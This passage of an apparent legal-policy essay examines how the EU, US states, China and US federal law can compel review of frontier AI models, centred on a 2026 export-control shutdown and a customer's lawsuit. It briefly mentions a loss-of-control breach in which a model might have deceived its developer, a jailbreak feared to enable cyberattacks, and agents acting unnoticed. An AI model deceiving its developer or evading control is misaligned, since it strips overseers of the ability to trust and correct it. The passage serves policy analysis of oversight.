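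Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information from a provider. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must specify the information, set a deadline, and state its legal basis, its purpose and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model if the information it has gathered is insufficient. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

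Under Article 93, the Commission may then request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any commitments it offers binding, whereas Anthropic's promises to Lutnick were not binding.

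On its face, Article 93 sets a lower standard for restricting or withdrawing a model than for reducing its risk. The clause on reducing risk requires an evaluation that has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but the clause on withdrawal does not repeat that condition, so the Commission would need only to consider the measure "necessary and appropriate". A provider would surely argue that the harsher remedy cannot require less evidence than the milder one.

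In 2026, the Commission moved from relying on companies' consent to compelling them. In May, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. By the end of August, the Commission had sent its first formal requests. Some concerned safety, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq.

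The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said companies had reported incidents, but her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports her view that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. That is a serious problem for any system that relies on incident reports, because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, even if the law requires them to.

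Virkkunen described information requests as the usual first step and said formal investigations could follow. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until the facilities are ready, it may have to rely on outside experts or the developers' own systems.

The duties in European law also apply only to models that providers place on the EU market. One of the models in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, and the Commission's power to evaluate it before release is less clear than its power over a model that Europeans already use.

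### Audits and reports in the states

California, New York and Illinois require developers to keep providing information but do not give officials a comparable power to test models. All three laws require safety plans, public reports on new models and incident reports. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York's amended act will give them 72 hours.

Illinois is the only one of the three to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must be audited every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the act (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must also publish a report when they deploy a substantially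 modified model.

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law, describes how the audits are meant to work. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted copies of whatever the developer has published. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

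The same version requires incident reports within 72 hours, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. California's law has the same condition. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so developers might not have to report a similar breach in either state, unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a much greater catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control.

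These duties could change if Congress overrides state law. For now, a developer that complies with all three states' laws regularly produces documents, and state officials can sue over missing or false ones. But they can't order a new test if a document worries them.

### Filing and security assessment in China

China reviews public AI services before and after launch. Under its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The filing rules give the provider ten working days to update the filing when the registered details change.

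Older Chinese rules on internet services, which the measures build on, require another assessment when a provider adds relevant functions, when its number of users grows significantly, or when illegal content has spread because its controls failed. The American bills have no trigger based on user growth. Chinese officials can also inspect a provider and make it explain its training data and algorithms.

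Much of this review concerns political content, so Congress could not copy it without serious First Amendment problems. The 2023 measures also exempt models that developers use only internally or for research, so a dangerous unreleased model could fall outside these rules.

### Government reviewers and private auditors

When a law requires a private audit, the state compels a review but does not conduct it. This affects what the reviewer looks for. An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the act and with the developer's own safety plan, so a developer could pass by following a poor plan. An NSA reviewer would look for dangerous capabilities whether or not the developer had planned for them.

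An auditor who finds a failure can report it but cannot withdraw the model. Anthropic's draft bill would require registered evaluators who find an imminent risk to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Hashim and colleagues report that both Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's new MONITOR Act rely on independent verifiers instead of direct government testing. Private verifiers can probably hire engineers faster than a federal agency. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also gives them some reason to be strict, because a verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

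Under the White House accord, companies promised to hire auditors by 31 December, but no law requires them to. The companies set the terms and can presumably end the arrangement.

### When officials may inspect without a warrant

A statute that authorizes repeated reviews must still satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and protects businesses as well as homes. Courts apply somewhat looser rules to administrative searches, which are meant to check compliance with regulations rather than find evidence of a crime.

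The Supreme Court upheld a very intrusive inspection system in *New York v. Burger* (1987). A state law let police inspect vehicle dismantlers without a warrant during business hours, and officers who entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn found stolen vehicles. The Court reasoned that dismantling was a closely regulated industry and that the inspections met three conditions: the government had a substantial interest in stopping car theft, surprise inspections were necessary to serve that interest, and the statute limited the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

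AI developers would rely on *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). A city ordinance required hotels to show their guest records to the police on demand, and a hotelier who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance 5–4 because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before facing a penalty. It also refused to treat hotels as closely regulated, noting that it had recognized only four such industries (liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a junkyard).

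Frontier AI probably does not belong on that list yet, because it has no long history of inspections and developers can still release models without a federal licence. The government's best reply is the Court's observation in *Patel* that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Officials could argue that a model able to disable a power grid does pose such a risk. But Congress would be unwise to depend on a court agreeing when it can satisfy *Patel* fairly easily.

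Suppose the Commerce Department demands a version of a released model without its safeguards. A statute could give the developer five days to challenge the demand in court, with fines starting only after the judge rules. The judge would ask whether the demand was within the department's authority, reasonably specific and relevant to the review. In an emergency, officials can act before a judge reviews the demand, because the Fourth Amendment has an exception for urgent danger.

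The trigger for a repeat review also affects how easily the review can be defended. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court required workplace safety inspectors to get a warrant if an employer refused entry, but they could get one without suspecting that particular employer if they showed that they had chosen the business under a neutral plan. A yearly review of every large developer fits that reasoning well. A review after an incident would instead rest on specific evidence. A power to inspect any developer whenever an official likes would be the hardest to defend, especially if the developer had recently criticized that official.

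Congress can't avoid these limits just by having private auditors do the inspections. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railroads as government searches because federal rules required or strongly encouraged them. But it upheld the tests, and a court would probably also uphold a yearly audit with clear limits.

### What happens to the developer's secrets

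Even a lawful inspection may expose information worth billions of dollars. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may have to pay if it takes them for public use.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides. The agency could use the data to assess rivals' products and disclose some of it to the public. The Court found that whether this was a taking depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so using or disclosing them against that guarantee could be a taking. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978, because it knew the new terms and chose to submit the data anyway.

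A review law should therefore specify from the start who may see a developer's secrets and what they may do with them. If the law promised secrecy in 2027 and then let officials publish the same files in 2029, the developer would normally be entitled to compensation, but not to an order stopping the review.

*Monsanto* may also help the government less than it seems to. The Court treated permission to sell a pesticide as a benefit that Congress could offer in return for data, but in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) it refused to treat selling raisins as such a benefit. A developer would argue that releasing software is an ordinary lawful business, like selling raisins, and the government would respond that a model which can help build a weapon is much more like a pesticide.

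The risk to secrets depends on how much material reviewers take off site. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Department demand code, training data, weights and details of a model's architecture, according to Biometric Update. The Illinois text and the FRONTIER Act let developers require their auditors to work on site and restrict copying and note-taking. Government reviewers could accept similar rules and test a model on the developer's machines, which would also avoid creating another copy of the weights that foreign spies could steal.

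Redactions protect secrets but make oversight somewhat harder. Under the Illinois text, state officials get only a redacted audit report, even when they ask for the report. The FRONTIER Act generally requires developers to send Commerce an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions, but its clause on audit reports mentions only the redacted version. If Congress wants officials to check an auditor's work, it should resolve that conflict by requiring developers to send the full report.

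### How consent or a contract changes the answer

If a developer freely agrees to a review, officials need neither a warrant nor a statute that compels access. They must stay within what the developer agreed to, so permission to test a model's hacking skills does not let them inspect its training data. The developer can also usually withdraw its consent, which makes consent a weak basis for reviews meant to continue for years.

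A contract is more durable because an agency buying a model could require the developer to provide access after every major update for as long as the agency uses it. If the developer refused, the agency could end the contract or seek damages, but it could not use the contract to withdraw the model from other customers.

The contract would also bind the government. If the government signed a promise of confidentiality and reviewers then leaked a developer's secrets, the developer would have a contract claim and a stronger claim under *Monsanto*.

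Consent counts only if it is voluntary. A developer that accepted a review after an official mentioned export controls could argue that it was coerced.

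## What limits courts can enforce

Anthropic never went to court over the export controls that took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American startup that makes software for litigators, sued on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington and dropped the case about two weeks later, before any judge ruled on its claims. Any future challenger will face the same questions about who may sue, what a court may review and how much judges trust officials on security.

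### What Legion asked for

In *Legion Legaltech v. United States* (No. 1:26-cv-02225), Legion asked the court to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against its enforcement (The Next Web, 2026). Legion claimed that the government had exceeded the export control statute (ECRA), the emergency powers statute (IEEPA) and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud (TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*).

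Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had not relied on IEEPA, but the part of ECRA he cited includes IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, which may explain the IEEPA claim. Harvard Law Review notes that Legion's complaint raised that exemption.

Legion wanted a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the order while the case continued. To get one, a plaintiff has to show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour an injunction. Legion called its harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because it could not regain ground lost in such a fast-moving field, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. "Existential" may have overstated the harm, since Anthropic's older models stayed available, but companies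 generally can't recover lost profits from the federal government, which makes it easier to call the loss irreparable.

### Who may sue

A plaintiff needs standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would probably remedy. A developer that receives a restriction order has standing almost automatically, because the order limits what it can do and exposes it to penalties.

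A customer has to trace its injury through the developer. Legion's complaint said that Anthropic "took no independent action to restrict Legion's access" and had simply obeyed the government. That was clearly true for Legion's developers in Canada, whom the letter covered, but less clear for its American staff, whom Anthropic shut out only because it could not tell users apart in time. Legion probably had standing for both groups. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge the approval of emissions rules that bound only carmakers, because the rules predictably reduced fuel sales.

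A state can't sue the federal government just to protect its residents from a federal law, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023). The state needs an injury of its own. It would probably have one if a state university lost access to a model its researchers used, since the Court let Missouri challenge President Biden's student debt plan because a public corporation the state had created would lose fees. Lost tax revenue is usually too indirect an injury. A state would have a much stronger case if officials withheld its broadband money under Executive Order 14365, which opposes state AI laws.

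People who want the government to review AI models more have the hardest time in court. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. A hospital that feared a new model could not force the Commerce Department to restrict it unless a statute required the department to act.

### Whether a live dispute remained

Lutnick withdrew the controls seven days after Legion sued. Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. A plaintiff can normally sue again after a first voluntary dismissal, but the dismissal gives the next plaintiff no ruling to cite. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's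 *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

If Legion had continued the case, the government would have argued that it was moot, because a federal court can decide only a live dispute and there was no longer an order to vacate. Legion would have had two replies.

Legion could have argued that a defendant can't end a case just by stopping the challenged conduct. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had removed a man from the No Fly List and declared that it would not put him back based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously kept his case alive because that declaration did not rule out listing him again for doing the same things. Legion could have cited BIS head Jeffrey Kessler's July reminder that the bureau could still restrict models. The government would have answered that Anthropic's new safeguards and promises had removed the reason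 for the order.

Legion could also have used the exception for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The D.C. Circuit, which hears appeals from Legion's trial court, ordinarily treats an order lasting less than two years as too short to litigate fully, so an 18-day order easily qualifies. But the plaintiff must also reasonably expect the same thing to happen to it again. Arthur Rothrock, Legion's chief executive, asked what would stop officials from doing this to "another company, like OpenAI". That is a fair policy question, but a judge would have asked whether Legion itself was likely to lose another model. Legion had a reasonable but far from certain argument that it was, because it builds its product on the newest models.

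A claim for money would have kept the dispute alive, but Legion had no good one. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel company's entire output during the First World War, and a customer with a valuable contract for some of that steel received no compensation. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it.

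### What ECRA removes from ordinary review

The APA lets a court set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's powers, violates the Constitution or was made without following a required procedure. The agency must hand over the record it relied on, and the court judges the decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. Lutnick's first letter, which gave no supporting facts, would have been very hard to defend under that standard.

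However, 50 U.S.C. 4821(a) exempts functions that officials exercise under ECRA from most of the APA, including the rules on public notice and comment and the whole chapter on judicial review. There is an exception for civil penalties, which require a hearing. A developer could in theory defy a letter and contest its legality at that hearing, but few executives would try it because wilful violations of ECRA can bring up to 20 years in prison.

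The exemption also removes the APA's waiver of the government's immunity from suits for an injunction. That may be one reason Legion named Lutnick as a defendant. Courts have long allowed suits against an official who exceeds his statutory powers, on the theory that he isn't acting for the government when he does so.

| Claim | Under ordinary APA review | Against an order under ECRA |
|---|---|---|
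| The agency lacked evidence or reasons | Yes | No, except as part of a constitutional claim |
| The agency misread its statute | Yes | Only if it plainly broke a clear command |
| The agency broke its own regulation | Yes | Doubtful |
| The agency violated the Constitution | Yes | Yes |

A voluntary review may be hard to challenge in court because the APA covers only final agency action, which usually means a decision with legal consequences. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that Executive Order 14409 does not specify consequences for not taking part, which leaves agencies room to develop incentives. If an agency formally disqualified non-participants from its contracts, they could challenge that decision. They would have a much weaker basis for a challenge if an official only phoned them about taking part.

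### Action beyond statutory power

The D.C. Circuit applied ECRA's exemption in a case about a Chinese spinning mill, Changji Esquel. In 2020 Commerce concluded that the mill used forced labour and so put it on the Entity List, which generally cuts foreign companies off from American exports. The mill argued that ECRA allowed such listings only for threats such as weapons programs and terrorism.

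In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, Judge Gregory Katsas (2022) wrote that the mill could still argue that Commerce had acted ultra vires, or beyond its legal powers. But it would have to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded those powers and broken a specific prohibition that was "clear and mandatory"; an ordinary misreading of the statute would not be enough. The mill lost, and the opinion repeats an earlier comparison of such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

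This test makes it difficult to challenge a letter like Lutnick's. The best argument against his letter was that using a model over the internet is not an export, and that argument relies heavily on the definition in BIS's regulations. Katsas questioned whether violating a regulation can ever count as acting ultra vires. ECRA's own definition of an export is open-ended, so a challenger would struggle to find a clear prohibition there.

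The *Changji* opinion also relied on a clause that lets the Secretary take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out ECRA unless other law prohibits it. The government would surely cite that clause to defend a control on AI models. The pending Remote Access Security Act would not help a developer challenging the control much. When the mill pointed to a bill that would have added human rights abuses to the listing criteria, the court replied that an unenacted bill could not create a clear command.

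Legion's claim about informational materials may be weaker on the merits, but it fits the test better because it rests on an express prohibition in ECRA. An argument that Commerce skipped the act's notice-and-comment process would also fit. But neither argument would have defeated Lutnick's separate military intelligence ground.

A plaintiff can't avoid the ultra vires test by calling every breach of a statute a breach of the Constitution. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), and distinguished *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case, because President Truman had claimed no statutory authority. But ECRA does not mention genuine constitutional claims, and under *Webster v. Doe* (1988) courts will not assume that Congress meant to bar them unless it clearly said so.

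### Who interprets the statute after *Loper Bright*

For 40 years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute under a rule known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now use their own judgment about what a statute means.

This would matter a great deal under a new review law subject to ordinary court review. If the FRONTIER Act allowed Commerce to stop models that pose an "imminent" risk, a judge would decide whether that word covers a danger years away. Under *Loper Bright*, judges may also give weight to an agency's reading if the agency adopted it early and has kept to it. BIS's old opinions on cloud computing meet that description much better than a new theory in a letter to one company.

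Congress can still leave some decisions to an agency. When a statute tells officials to judge what is "appropriate" or "reasonable", a court checks that they stayed within their authority and reasoned sensibly. Courts might treat "significant" the same way. A judge would decide what kinds of threat the law covers, and officials would have some discretion to decide whether a given model poses one.

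*Loper Bright* may not change much for orders under ECRA, because the decision interpreted section 706 of the APA, one of the sections ECRA makes inapplicable. The *Changji* opinion came two years earlier and described ultra vires review as even more deferential than *Chevron*, so a developer could argue that comparing it to *Chevron* no longer makes sense. It could add that Chief Justice John Roberts also relied on the much older principle that courts say what the law is. The government probably has the better argument for now, because in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), a year after *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court described ultra vires review in similarly narrow terms and used the same football comparison.

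### The major questions doctrine and national security

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power companies away from coal under a little-used section of an old statute. The size of the power claimed matters more than the size of the order. An order taking two models offline for 18 days may not raise a major question, but claiming a power to license every frontier model probably does.

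Whether the doctrine applies to national security is disputed. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in a 2025 concurrence that it does not, because Congress usually intends to give the President broad discretion in that field and knows it cannot predict every threat. ECRA gives this argument some support, since Congress wrote it in 2018 with emerging technology in mind and told the Secretary to act on national security grounds.

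The counterargument is that officials can label almost any economic measure a security measure. If that label were enough to exempt a measure, the doctrine would no longer apply where officials claim the most power. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the February 2026 tariff case, three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine despite the link to foreign affairs. The other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough, so neither view of the doctrine had a majority.

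Courts could sensibly divide the cases by what the order does, though none has yet done so for AI. A ban on sending a model's weights to the Chinese military is close to what export laws have always done, so a court has little reason to demand extra clarity. A rule that decides which software Americans may use at home deserves more suspicion, even if officials cite foreign hackers to justify it.

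The doctrine also helps much less in ultra vires review, where a plaintiff needs to show a clear and mandatory prohibition. It is a tool for interpreting unclear statutes, and the *Changji* opinion holds that such tools can't establish that kind of prohibition.

### Due process and a letter that takes effect the same day

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to deprive anyone of property without due process of law. The most useful precedent for a developer is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (D.C. Cir. 2014).

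In 2012 Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, near airspace the Navy used for training. CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, ordered Ralls to stop work, and President Obama then ordered it to sell. Neither showed Ralls the evidence. The D.C. Circuit could not review the President's findings, but it held that before losing its property, Ralls should have had notice of the decision, access to the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence.

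The June letter to Anthropic did badly on all three. The company had about 90 minutes' notice, by its own account received only verbal evidence, and could reply only after the models were offline. Kessler told Congress that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, is responsible for assessing models, S&P Global reported. Under *Ralls*, officials would presumably have had to show Anthropic the unclassified parts of any CAISI assessment they relied on.

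The government could argue that Anthropic lost no property, since the Supreme Court said in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904) that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. But Anthropic owned the models and had contracts to supply them, and the order forced it to stop serving Americans as well. A court that found a property interest in Oregon wind farms would probably find one here.

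The government's better defence is urgency, because officials may sometimes act before hearing objections. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately, partly because the operator could request temporary relief and get an answer within five days. If officials honestly believed that the Fable 5 jailbreak could release a cyber weapon, due process did not require them to wait a month for Anthropic's comments.

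It did require a prompt hearing afterwards, and the letter was weakest on this point. Lutnick's staff met Anthropic's almost daily, which counts in the government's favor, but a company can't effectively rebut evidence it has not seen. BIS's rules appear to let a company appeal within 45 days to the Under Secretary, Kessler. The order normally stays in force during the appeal, and Kessler would be reviewing a decision signed by his boss. A court could reasonably ask for a more neutral decision-maker.

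This claim would be much harder for a customer to make. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), nursing home residents had no right to a hearing when the government cut off the home's funding, because the decision harmed them only indirectly. Legion's loss of access was similarly indirect.

A developer that wins on due process may also gain less than it hopes. Ralls won the right to see unclassified evidence and answer it, but the court did not cancel the President's order. The parties settled in 2015, so no court decided whether the evidence justified ordering the sale.

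### Whether "significant threat" is enough of a standard

If Congress simply let the Commerce Secretary stop any AI deployment that poses a "significant threat", a developer could argue that Congress had handed over its lawmaking power.

Since 1928, the Supreme Court has allowed Congress to delegate power if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the official. The Court has found that principle missing only in 1935, when it struck down two parts of a New Deal law. It has upheld instructions to regulate broadcasting in the "public interest" and to set "fair and equitable" prices. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), it unanimously upheld a duty to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health" and explained that a statute need not state how much harm is too much.

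The latest major decision is *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect "sufficient" money from telecommunications companies to support service for poor and rural customers. The challengers wanted a numerical cap. The Court ruled 6–3 for the commission because the statute made clear both Congress's policy and the limits on the commission's power.

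The closest precedent for a review law may be *Touby v. United States* (1991). The case concerned a statute that let the Attorney General temporarily ban new drugs when necessary to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this standard, even though people could go to prison for breaking a ban. But the statute also required him to consider specific factors and give 30 days' notice, and it limited how long a temporary ban could last.

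The phrase "significant threat" alone offers none of that. It does not specify whether the threat must be to lives, computer networks or the government's reputation. Under *Whitman*, Congress must also give more guidance when it grants broader power, and this power could reach an entire industry. The law would probably still survive, because a judge would read the phrase in light of the statute's title, purposes and other sections, and might also narrow its meaning. In the 1980 Benzene case, Justice William Rehnquist would have struck down the workplace safety provision as an unlawful delegation, and Justice John Paul Stevens read a "significant risk" requirement into the statute partly to avoid that problem.

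The three dissenters in *Consumers' Research* would have enforced a stricter rule, so Congress would be taking a needless risk by relying on two words. A list of harms, a time limit and a required finding would remove most of that risk. The developer could also argue that the law is too vague for people to know what it forbids. That argument is weaker if penalties apply only after the Secretary has issued a specific order.

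### Where judges defer on security facts

Judges defer most readily to predictions, such as whether China's military will obtain a model or how it could use one, because they rarely think they can judge these questions better than intelligence officials. Under *Changji*, courts give an additional layer of deference when an agency interprets a statute about foreign policy or national security. Officials can also show a judge classified evidence that the company never sees.

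Courts defer less to the government on facts they can check. In 2021 the Pentagon put Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, on a list of companies linked to China's military. It relied mainly on an award the Chinese government had given Xiaomi's founder and on the company's investments in 5G and AI. A federal judge in Washington found this evidence inadequate and suspended the designation, and the Pentagon soon dropped it. But a company challenging an ECRA order would not get the full APA review that Xiaomi had.

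The two rulings on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk differed in how much they deferred to the Pentagon. Judge Rita Lin wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026), while a divided D.C. Circuit panel accepted the Pentagon's fears about how Claude might behave.

In a dispute over a model's release, a judge would probably not second-guess an official's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of a major cyberattack. The judge could more comfortably ask whether anyone had tested the jailbreak on harder tasks, and whether officials had made any comparison with rival models that the statute required. Congress can therefore strengthen court review by requiring findings about things that testers can measure.

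### Why a company may settle before a ruling

Litigation is slow compared with the commercial life of a model. Changji Esquel, a mill, went on the Entity List in July 2020, and the D.C. Circuit took until July 2022 to decide only that the mill was unlikely to win. Anthropic won a preliminary injunction against the supply-chain designation within a month of the formal notices, but even a case that fast would have outlasted the 18-day shutdown.

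The developer also has good reason to choose its lawsuits carefully, because it has to keep working with the government it sues and may fear punishment for resisting it. BIS may decide its next export licence, and other agencies may be its customers. During the shutdown, Anthropic said it was "grateful to the administration" for trying to resolve the matter quickly. In October it told the D.C. Circuit that the supply-chain ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

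A developer that settles can give up more than it seems to. Anthropic got its models back by promising officials early access to future ones, which a judge who struck down the letter would not have asked for. But losing in court would have been worse, because a ruling that using a model over the internet is an export would bind the company for years and probably help the government against Anthropic's rivals too.

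Officials have their own reason to avoid a judgment. If they lift a doubtful order before a court rules, they can still use the same legal theory against the next developer.
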